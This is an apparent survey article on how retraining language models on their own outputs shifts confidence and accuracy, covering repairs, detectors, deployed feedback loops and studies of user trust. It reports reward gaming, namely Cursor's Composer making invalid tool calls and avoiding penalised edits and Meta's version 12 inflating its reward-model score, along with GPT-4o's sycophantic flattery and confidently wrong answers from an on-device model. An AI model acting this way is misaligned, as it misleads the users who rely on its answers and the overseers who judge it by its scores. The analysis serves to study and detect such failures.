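Accuracy also had little room to fall in the run that Shihab and colleagues describe in most detail. Before any fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B did no better than guessing, scoring 30% on a task with three possible answers and 39% and 49% on two tasks with two. After training on an unrelated task, its coverage on the three-answer task fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy moved by two points. The fall in coverage shows that the model had become much surer of wrong answers, but the stable accuracy is very weak evidence because the model was already guessing.

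Coverage in that run also recovered by itself. Averaged over the six tasks, it fell from 90% to 67% after the first update, was 66% after the third, and reached 93% after the last. Yet Shihab and colleagues report an average final drop of 15 points over three runs with the same model and tasks, and say results typically vary by only 1 to 3 points. They call the detailed run representative, but it can't be if that average is right.

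Methods that protect accuracy did not stop coverage from falling. When Llama-3 8B was trained on a mixed sequence of tasks, keeping 5% of the earlier training examples cut its accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points.

The repair they propose is simple. The operator keeps 200 labeled examples per task out of the training data and uses them to recompute that task's cut-off after every update. This reduced the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to 1.5. Results for Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence show what the number of examples contributes:

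| Labeled examples per task | Coverage loss, in points |
|---|---|
| None (old cut-off) | 33.1 |
| 50 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 |

Using a single cut-off for all tasks worked less well, with a loss of 5.6 points, because it guarantees 90% coverage only across the tasks combined, so coverage on individual tasks can be lower.

A new cut-off changes which answers go into the set but doesn't change the model, so it can't recover lost accuracy. Shihab and colleagues give contradictory figures for the accuracy loss after this repair, with 8 points in one table and 1.9 in another for the same model and tasks. Only the 8 makes sense, since the loss without the repair was 8.3.

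Restored coverage can also hide a loss of knowledge. A model that has become worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones needs larger sets to reach 90% coverage, and a set that lists every option has perfect coverage but gives the user no information. Shihab and colleagues don't report the sizes of their sets. An operator who uses this repair should track the average set size after each update, because if sets grow while coverage stays constant, the model's answers have become less informative.

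### Matching entropy repairs confidence, not knowledge

Where retraining has mainly changed how sure a model is, an operator can correct much of the change without new labels. Sumit and colleagues did this by entropy matching, which they adapted from earlier work on recalibration:

1. Calibrate the original model once, using labeled questions.
2. Record its average entropy on a fixed set of questions.
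3. After each round, find the temperature that gives the new model the same average entropy on those questions.

A single temperature restores only the average, so the confidence of individual answers may still differ from the original model's.

The results were close to what labels could achieve:

| Model and training | ECE with the original temperature | With entropy matching | With a temperature refitted on labels |
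|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard loop | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Matching made no difference to the standard loop, where even fresh labels would hardly have helped. It helped most when training had left the model severely underconfident. Matching did clearly worse than labels only with label smoothing, which trains a model on slightly softened targets. It gave an ECE of 0.102, against 0.081 with labels, probably because the softened targets had changed the shape of the probabilities as well as their sharpness.

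The method relies on accuracy staying where it was, as it did in this loop. An invented example shows what happens when it doesn't:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, calibrated | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Surer, equally accurate | 84% | 88% | about 85% |
| Surer, less accurate | 76% | 88% | about 85% |
| More accurate, rightly surer | 92% | 92% | about 85% |

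Matching gives the same confidence in every row. It corrects the second model, leaves the third about nine points overconfident, and makes the fourth about seven points underconfident. The third case is silent degradation, which matching would make harder to notice because the operator would see steady confidence in every round.

The temperature that matching selects is therefore worth recording as a separate signal. In the idealised loop that samples at temperature 0.8, this selected temperature would rise by 25% every round. A steady rise shows that the model is sharpening, even though the corrected confidence stays flat. It can't show whether the model is also losing accuracy.

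### Screening the text before training

An operator can also check the training data for problems before they affect the model. A team that retrains on its model's stored answers already knows which text the model wrote, so it needs to keep records more than it needs a detector. A detector is useful when the text comes from the web, from users or from records of mixed origin.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, developed a score for such collections. It combines three measurements:

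- The variety of words in each document.
- How quickly the frequencies of word sequences tail off from common to rare.
- How much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is.

The score is the distance between the collection's values and those of clean human text, adjusted for normal variation. It doesn't need labels or access to the model that wrote the text, but it needs human text from before generative AI was common.

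The tests were very small. Myakala and colleagues tested whether the score rises with the share of generated text, using 36 collections of 20 documents built from a handful of human sentences and repetitive templates. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.930 with the share of template text, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Word variety alone had a higher correlation, 0.969, which isn't surprising because repetitive templates are what a count of different words detects best.

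A separate test measured how well the score distinguished human documents from text written by four small language models. AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, but each comparison used only 12 human and 12 generated documents. No test included text from models retrained on their own outputs, so the results don't show whether the score can detect such retraining.

SynthSentry is designed on the assumption that the variety of words within a document will fall, but in text from Srivastava's retrained GPT-2, variety within 100-word stretches rose. SynthSentry's combined score might still detect this change because it measures distance in either direction, whereas a simple alarm for falling variety would miss it.

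False alarms depended heavily on how Myakala and colleagues set the threshold, which they intended to flag 5% of clean documents. When they set it using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the score flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. When they used a separate set of 100 clean documents, it flagged between 4% and 7% in every field. Most of these documents came from templates, though, and real clinical or legal writing varies more.

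They also tested whether screening out suspicious text helps the next model. They mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% generated text, then fine-tuned a small model on it after removing different amounts. With nothing removed, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other, so screening could hardly improve recall. When they removed three quarters of the text, recall fell to six and five because the screening had begun to discard the facts.

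A model's token probabilities can also help identify text it wrote. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B gave clearly higher token probabilities to its own text than to text it hadn't seen. The original model gave both about the same probabilities. They used the difference to decide which tokens to skip in training. An operator could instead use it as a warning signal by checking whether the average token probability of incoming text rises from round to round. This would need no labels, but the average would also rise if the text shifted towards more routine subjects, since a model also gives high probabilities to formulaic human text.

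A model's own text can be more predictable to it than human text, but this signal is likely to be weakest when screening would help most. If the model's token probabilities match human writing and it samples exactly from them, its own text is no more predictable to it than human text, so there is no difference to detect. A gap in predictability appears when sampling favours likely tokens or the model becomes overconfident. In the medical-records loop, the gap was very large by the last round, but the reports had already lost most of their vocabulary by then.

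## What has been observed in deployed systems

Several companies now retrain their products' models on text those models wrote. Most also include a record of how users reacted to the text, which the laboratory loops lacked. These reactions add information from outside the model, but they don't reliably show whether an answer is right, because users can accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

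No public case appears to show that retraining a deployed model on its own outputs made it less accurate. Companies have published accounts of products that got worse in other ways, and these are useful evidence about detecting a decline in quality.

### Products that learn from their own outputs

The fastest published loops belong to Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it on the suggestions that users accept and reject. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is

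$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so training favors showing a suggestion only if users would accept it more than a quarter of the time.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and the improvement was mostly fewer rejected ones. That makes the editor less distracting, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

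Cursor also retrains Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. The company then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows up to 33 versions a week. At that pace, an undetectable loss of 0.05 percentage points per version would add up to about 1.7 points in a week, so it is especially important to compare new versions with a frozen older one.

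On 24 April 2026, GitHub began a similar programme, training models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). The data include outputs that users accepted or modified. Modified outputs include users' corrections, but when a user accepts an output unchanged, any mistake they missed enters the training data. GitHub reports that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several languages. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, also writes that feedback from production drives its training runs.

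*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, candidate models write several responses to logged user prompts. A reward model scores the responses by predicting which one people would prefer, and the best one enters the training set if its score is high enough. The team rebuilds this set for every version, but always starts training from the same Llama 3.1 model and mixes in Llama's original fine-tuning data.

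OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes a model on responses written by people or by existing models. It then has the model write new responses, rates them and makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

| Product | How often a new version appears | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | About every 1.5 to 2 hours | Whether users accept suggestions |
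| Cursor Composer | As often as every five hours | Test suites and A/B tests |
| GitHub Copilot | No schedule given | Acceptance by users |
| Meta's AI characters | Eight versions in about nine months after launch | Paid annotators, public benchmarks and week-long A/B tests |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Five major updates in about a year | Test sets, expert testers and small A/B tests |

*An A/B test gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a group that keeps the old one.*

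Cursor releases new models unusually often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and release a new model every few months.

### When the reward and the check measure the same thing

Many of these checks and many of the rewards measure users' reactions, so a new version can score well on both without being more accurate.

Composer's training went wrong in two ways that illustrate the risk. Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, so these calls carried no penalty. The model began to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise the model for code it never wrote. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until monitoring caught the problem. Jackson and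 colleagues fixed both faults by changing the reward. They argue that such faults are harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but less so for a wrong fact that users can't check.

Meta had a clearer failure with version 12 of its character model. The reward model scored version 12's responses above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Training had raised the score that was meant to stand for use, but in the A/B test the share of people using the characters hardly changed, and the amount of use among those people fell by 2.9%.

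Nie and colleagues now treat a score above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts, as a sign of trouble. The three later versions stayed within the limit and did better than their predecessors. This only weakly supports the exact threshold, because seven of the eight versions released after launch succeeded, and at that rate three successes in a row would happen about two thirds of the time anyway. The gap between the two sets of prompts is more useful because it comes from data with a different origin. But success was measured by engagement, and people may enjoy talking to a character that gets facts wrong.

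### The nearest public case

The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models remain the closest documented example of an unwanted habit returning to a model's training through its own outputs. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The optional personality that OpenAI had rewarded for such language accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 without that personality, and mentions still rose compared with GPT-5.4.

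That last rise suggests that the habit had spread through training, but it doesn't measure how much the reused outputs contributed. Rewards in one setting can also change a model's behavior in others, and OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality's instructions. The company did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the reused outputs.

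To show that training on its own outputs made a deployed model less accurate, a company would need to compare the old version with two new ones that differed only in whether their training data included those outputs. It would need to test all three on labeled questions kept out of training. Product updates rarely allow this comparison. OpenAI, for example, tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update.

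The lack of a public case is weak evidence that the problem doesn't occur. Companies that check outputs against outside evidence may well have avoided it. Companies also have little reason to publish a controlled test showing that they made a product less accurate, and an accidental loss of accuracy could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

### What the incidents reveal about detection

Three other incidents have public accounts that give dates. None involved a model losing accuracy because it trained on its own answers, and two involved no retraining.

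| Incident | Cause | What the tests found | Who noticed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training changes, including a reward based on user feedback | Mostly good results | OpenAI staff, partly from user feedback | About three days from the start of the release |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Three faults in the systems that run the model | No sign of what users were reporting | Users | 30 days from the first fault to its first fix |
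| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | A lower default effort, a software bug and a new instruction | No sign at first | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days from each change to its reversal |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

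Before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the user results were favorable. In its early assessment, OpenAI suggests that several changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

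Those ratings were also among the measures in the A/B test. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, rewarding the model for high ratings encourages it to flatter, which then improves its test results. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not come from users. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also acknowledged giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A trial lasting a few days cannot show whether people still value flattering answers months later.

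Anthropic's 2025 incident was different because the model's weights had not changed. One fault sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, another occasionally corrupted the output, and a third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, the first fault began on 5 August, and detailed user reports helped isolate the problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that developers were widely sharing examples of weaker answers by late August.

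The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (McAllister, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then greatly increased that share. It peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

A standard test could miss the early stage, as a rough calculation shows. If one misrouted request in ten turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would fall by 0.08 percentage points at first and 1.6 points at the peak. Under the formula for comparing two versions on the same questions, an operator would need about 9,800 questions to detect the first fall and 490 to detect the second. Random variation between answers would raise both numbers. The questions would also have to pass through the faulty servers. Anthropic has since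 decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Willison (2025) quotes two further reasons from Anthropic's account. The model often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its final answer could still pass a test. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

In the 2026 incident, the coding product Claude Code got worse although Anthropic had again not retrained the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three product changes, each affecting different users at different times. One, an instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed instructions one line at a time and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop with that instruction in place. Anthropic also found the early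 complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

None of these accounts describes a monitor that tracked the model's confidence, so they don't show whether one would have helped. It might have helped with the compiler fault, which sometimes removed the most likely token before the system chose one. The replacement tokens would have had lower probabilities under the model, and a log of those probabilities could have shown the drop. Retraining a model on its own outputs changes the weights that produce both the answer and its probability, so the same log could look normal while accuracy fell.

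User complaints were valuable because people noticed at least some of the symptoms, such as flattery, forgetfulness, broken code and stray Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers. Most readers would not report a wrong date in a fluent answer because they would not notice it.

### A deployed model that is always sure

An August 2026 audit, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu), found that such answers can come with little warning. It tested the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. The model runs on the user's device, usually with no second system checking its answers. The researchers asked it factual questions and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100.

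The model's average stated confidence was 98.8, but its expected calibration error was 70.1 points, which implies an accuracy of about 29%. It gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 80 on 67.9% of the questions. The AUROC was 0.471, which means its stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Stated confidence was already about 99%, so it could rise by at most 1.2 points. If an update cut the model's accuracy from 29% to 20%, its stated confidence could stay at 99%. An app that hid answers below 80% confidence would hide almost nothing before or after the update. The three open models in the comparison had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so the problem isn't limited to Apple's model.

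The wording of the answers also gave little indication of which were right. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 high-confidence answers, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging words. A classifier that used all 15 features to predict which answers were right had an AUROC of only 0.55.

Agreement among repeated answers worked much better. The researchers asked each question five times and withheld the answer when the responses disagreed too much. The results on a test of 103 questions convert to these counts:

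| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five responses, with disagreements withheld | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The method removed most of the wrong answers, but it also removed 20 right ones and required five times as much computation. Agreement could therefore still help identify wrong answers when stated confidence does not. The method would be a poor choice for a model whose developer uses consensus training, because that training directly raises agreement.

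The 67.9% figure may be somewhat too high, because the automatic grader required an exact match after minor clean-up and could have rejected correct answers that were worded differently. The same grader scored every model, so this affects the comparison between models less than the absolute rate. Pandey and colleagues also did not record which build of the software they tested. Their fixed questions are public, so others could test a later version, but they would not know exactly which build they were comparing it with.

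The audit examined one model at one time and did not investigate how Apple trained it, so it is not evidence that retraining caused the errors. It does show that a widely distributed model can already have stated confidence that would give no warning if the model got worse.

### How realistic the collapse experiments are

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many predictions of collapse depend on conditions that leading laboratories don't create. They describe five trends in pretraining: more computing power, more data, better data, generated text that accumulates alongside human text, and a shrinking share of human text. They give more weight to studies that match these trends, and so expect no catastrophic rise in average error. This conclusion relies partly on the accumulation theorems.

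Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse would take. If random drift is the only source of error, the expected number of rounds before only one answer remains is proportional to the number of samples per round times the entropy of the starting probabilities. Public human text contains roughly a quadrillion tokens. Taking this simple model at face value, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

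Dohmatob and colleagues disagree, arguing that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent a critical loss of performance unless the generated share becomes vanishingly small. Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. Both sides of the wider debate have discussed an experiment in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

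A model can lose accuracy on rare subjects without collapsing, which is the better reply to the argument about realism. Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this. They note that average error can stay stable while error on rare data gets worse, and they forecast that some rare data will be lost, though they leave open how much and how quickly.

Their timescale also depends on treating all text as one very large sample. If a product's log holds only 20 answers to an unusual question, the same formula predicts a drift to a single answer about 50 trillion times faster than for a quadrillion samples with the same starting entropy. Shared weights would reduce the difference, but the size of the web does little to protect a subject that rarely appears in the training data. The simulated medical-records loop lost rare findings, but it replaced all the real records, so the objection about realism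 applies to it.

The product loops fit neither side of the debate well. Schaeffer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no frontier model had started training from its predecessor's weights, but Cursor adjusts the weights of its current Composer model in every cycle. Cursor also tries to train only on fresh outputs from the current version, and Meta rebuilds its set of selected responses each time, so both companies replace old outputs with new ones when they fine-tune.

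These companies also use rewards from people, paid annotators and outside tests, which most collapse experiments leave out. These checks make a general breakdown less likely, since users would complain and scores would fall. They protect rare subjects much less, because the acceptance and engagement figures that Cursor, GitHub and Meta publish are averages, and a loss on a subject few people ask about would barely change them.

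## Studies of people who rely on confident answers

If nobody measures a retrained model's accuracy, only its users can notice that it has got worse. Experiments suggest they would often miss the decline, because readers are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and seldom find out later which answers were right.

### What people can tell from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence with its readers' confidence. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The readers never saw the model's probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

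| Model and task | Model's probabilities | Readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

*Results for 122 readers who saw each model's default explanations.*

The readers did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Some of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked questions that covered the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. But this choice doesn't explain why the readers ranked the answers so much worse than the models' own probabilities did.

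Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording and length. Readers were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although length didn't help them judge whether answers were correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was.

If a retrained model's answers kept the same tone and length, readers would therefore have little reason to lower their confidence in them, even if more of the answers were wrong. If retraining made the answers longer or removed the hedges, readers would probably become more confident in them.

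### Confidence labels can help or mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when they can see the system's confidence. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice from a simulated AI labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high-confidence and wrong advice low-confidence, and by 2 points when the labels were reversed. The researchers call these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but they are closer to perfect discrimination between right and wrong advice and its reverse, and a real model would fall somewhere in between.

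They also computed an index of how readily people gave up a right answer for wrong advice. It was 0.14 when the wrong advice was labelled low confidence, 0.07 for medium and 0.46 for high. Sharpening can move a model's wrong answers from medium to high confidence, where wrong advice did the most harm in this experiment. However, every participant saw the same advice and label on a given puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the effect.

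### Would users notice a decline?

Users need to find out when an answer was wrong before they can adjust their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback affects trust. Participants answered questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Depending on the participant, the model was right on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

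| Model's record on the first four questions | Experiment 1, with feedback | Experiment 2, no feedback | Experiment 3, with feedback | Experiment 3, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

*Share of participants who adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.*

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference, even when it had been wrong four times out of four. Experiment 3 is the stronger test because it assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was also the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the always-right model as making fewer errors, but followed it no more often than the others.

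A model that is always wrong should be much easier to notice than one whose accuracy slips by a few points. But Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, which the developer of an ordinary assistant would not do. Five short conversations also can't show what people learn over months.

The researchers point out that people often get worse feedback in everyday life than in the experiments. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application has many possible causes besides a chatbot's suggestions. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

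People may misjudge how much to trust an AI even when they get immediate feedback. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a simulated AI's stated confidence, then bet up to 10 cents on whether it was right. They did this for 60 invented questions and learned the result after each one. One group saw five confidently wrong answers in a row after the first ten questions. That group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only well-calibrated confidence.

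The group's bets stayed low through the remaining 45 questions, although the AI's confidence was reliable again. Members of the group earned about 4.0 cents per question after the errors, compared with 5.2 cents in the other group. In a version with only one confidently wrong answer, the drop in bets was small and could have been due to chance. An occasional extra error might therefore barely change trust, while a cluster of errors could make people too cautious.

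The closest any of these experiments came to following users through a decline was a chess study. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, had 100 people solve 30 chess problems with AI advice. For one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after problem 20. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the results:

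| Problems | AI's accuracy | Share of good moves by the players |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The moves players chose before seeing the advice got no worse, so the loss came from following it. By the last five problems, only 4 of the 48 players in Liu's individual analysis had recovered to 90% of their earlier performance. These players got feedback on each problem and faced a sudden 60-point drop. A retrained model would probably decline much less in each round, and its users would often get no feedback.

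Even a user who checks every answer would take a long time to detect a small decline in accuracy, because results vary by chance. If the user knows that a model used to be right 84% of the time and its accuracy falls to 76%, they need to check about 180 new answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Trust can also rise simply because people keep using a system. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a language model's help. Their trust in the model rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, and their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount.

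No published field study appears to have followed people using a deployed language model as it got worse. *Missing Pieces* (2024) is a field study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid over time, but the uncertainty it examines comes mainly from changing demand for their work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) lists the effect of repeated use and software updates on trust as a subject for future research.

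### Where errors stay hidden

People are most likely to catch an error in a subject they already know. The first two experiments by Jones and colleagues opened with a question that participants had answered confidently. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the final questions, where participants had been least sure, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. The advantage of being right on the first question was much smaller in Experiment 3, so its size is uncertain. But people often consult a model about things they don't know, where they are least likely to spot a mistake.

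How often people question an answer seems to depend on the task. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 98,007 real conversations. When an answer contained something checkable and the user responded to it, 28.7% of the replies asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The researchers then identified the tenth of longer conversations where users did this most. These made up 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing.

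These figures measure the doubts users expressed, not the errors they caught. A user may check an answer elsewhere without mentioning it, or dispute one that is right. The logs also come from people who shared their conversations, so they may not represent all users. Still, the pattern is plausible, because users see immediately when code fails to run but get no such signal from a false claim in a well-written paragraph. A false "no acute findings" in an X-ray report, as in the medical-records simulation, could likewise go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

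### Trusting only the surest answers

A careful user might decide to rely only on the fifth of answers with the highest confidence. In the quiz-answer loop that Sumit and colleagues ran, accuracy in that group fell from 86.7% to 80.0% while overall accuracy barely moved. Counting the errors on all 600 test questions shows how:

| Wrong answers | Before retraining | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
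| Among the 120 surest | 16 | 24 |
| Among the other 480 | 240 | 236 |
| In total | 256 | 260 |

The 120 most confident answers gained eight errors and the other 480 lost four, so the total rose by only four. Someone who used all 600 answers would hardly be affected, but someone who used only the 120 most confident would act on 50% more errors. A person who relies on 2,000 such answers a year would act on 400 errors instead of about 267.

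This user would also struggle to notice the change. Even if they knew the starting error rate, they would need to check about 230 answers from the most confident group to detect a rise from 13.3% to 20.0%. The model would have to answer more than 1,100 questions to produce that many.

### Software that acts on a threshold

Software often uses a fixed confidence threshold instead of a fixed share of answers. Sharpening then causes a further problem, because more answers pass the threshold. Suppose a program handles 1,000 two-option questions. It releases answers with at least 90% confidence, refers those between 60% and 90% to a person, and abstains below 60%. The model starts out calibrated. Two rounds of idealised sharpening at temperature 0.8 then raise its confidence without changing any of its top answers:

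| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence before | Action before | Confidence after | Action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 95% | Release | 99% | Release |
| 300 | 85% | 85% | Refer | 94% | Release |
| 300 | 75% | 75% | Refer | 85% | Refer |
| 200 | 55% | 55% | Abstain | 58% | Abstain |

Before sharpening, the program releases 200 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Afterwards it releases 500, of which 55 are wrong. The error rate among released answers rises from 5% to 11%, although the model is as accurate as before. Referrals fall from 600 to 300, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

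Releasing the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, however high or low that confidence is, would prevent this failure. This kind of sharpening doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the program would keep releasing the same 200. Entropy matching would also help, by returning confidence to its original level. But neither method helps when retraining damages the ranking, as it did in the quiz-answer loop. Only a labeled random sample of the released answers would reveal that damage.

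Raising the confidence threshold for giving an answer means withholding many right answers along with the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example with well-calibrated confidence, in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means withholding more than half of the right answers. So many are lost because the confidence levels of right and wrong answers overlap so much.

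Referring a question to a person adds a safeguard only if that person's judgement is independent of the model's. Liu also reanalysed a study in which 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged cases before and after seeing AI advice. On the five cases where the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. In a similar study, in which 244 non-experts made judgements about art, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0%.

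Advice can also make people less willing to say they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Marcoccia, Capraro and colleagues in which the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% when participants had access to AI advice. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Much of the advice must have been wrong for accuracy to fall that far, so the figures don't measure the usual effect of AI help, but they suggest that a reviewer who sees a wrong answer may stop admitting doubt.

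### How well the proposed protections work

Showing users the model's uncertainty has had mixed results as a remedy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

| Uncertainty shown | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the model | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
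|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Shading on each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, by about six percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The link figures are doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives rates of 11.8% and 20.4% for right and wrong answers with this display, which can't average 31.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores in place of outside evidence. Doing so would be especially risky with a retrained model whose confidence no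 longer matched its accuracy.

Readers could better judge whether an answer was right when its wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. Readers' confidence then tracked accuracy more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, readers' own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate, probably because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. The method also passes on any errors in the model's confidence, so if retraining had made the model surer of its mistakes, the wording would make readers surer of them too.

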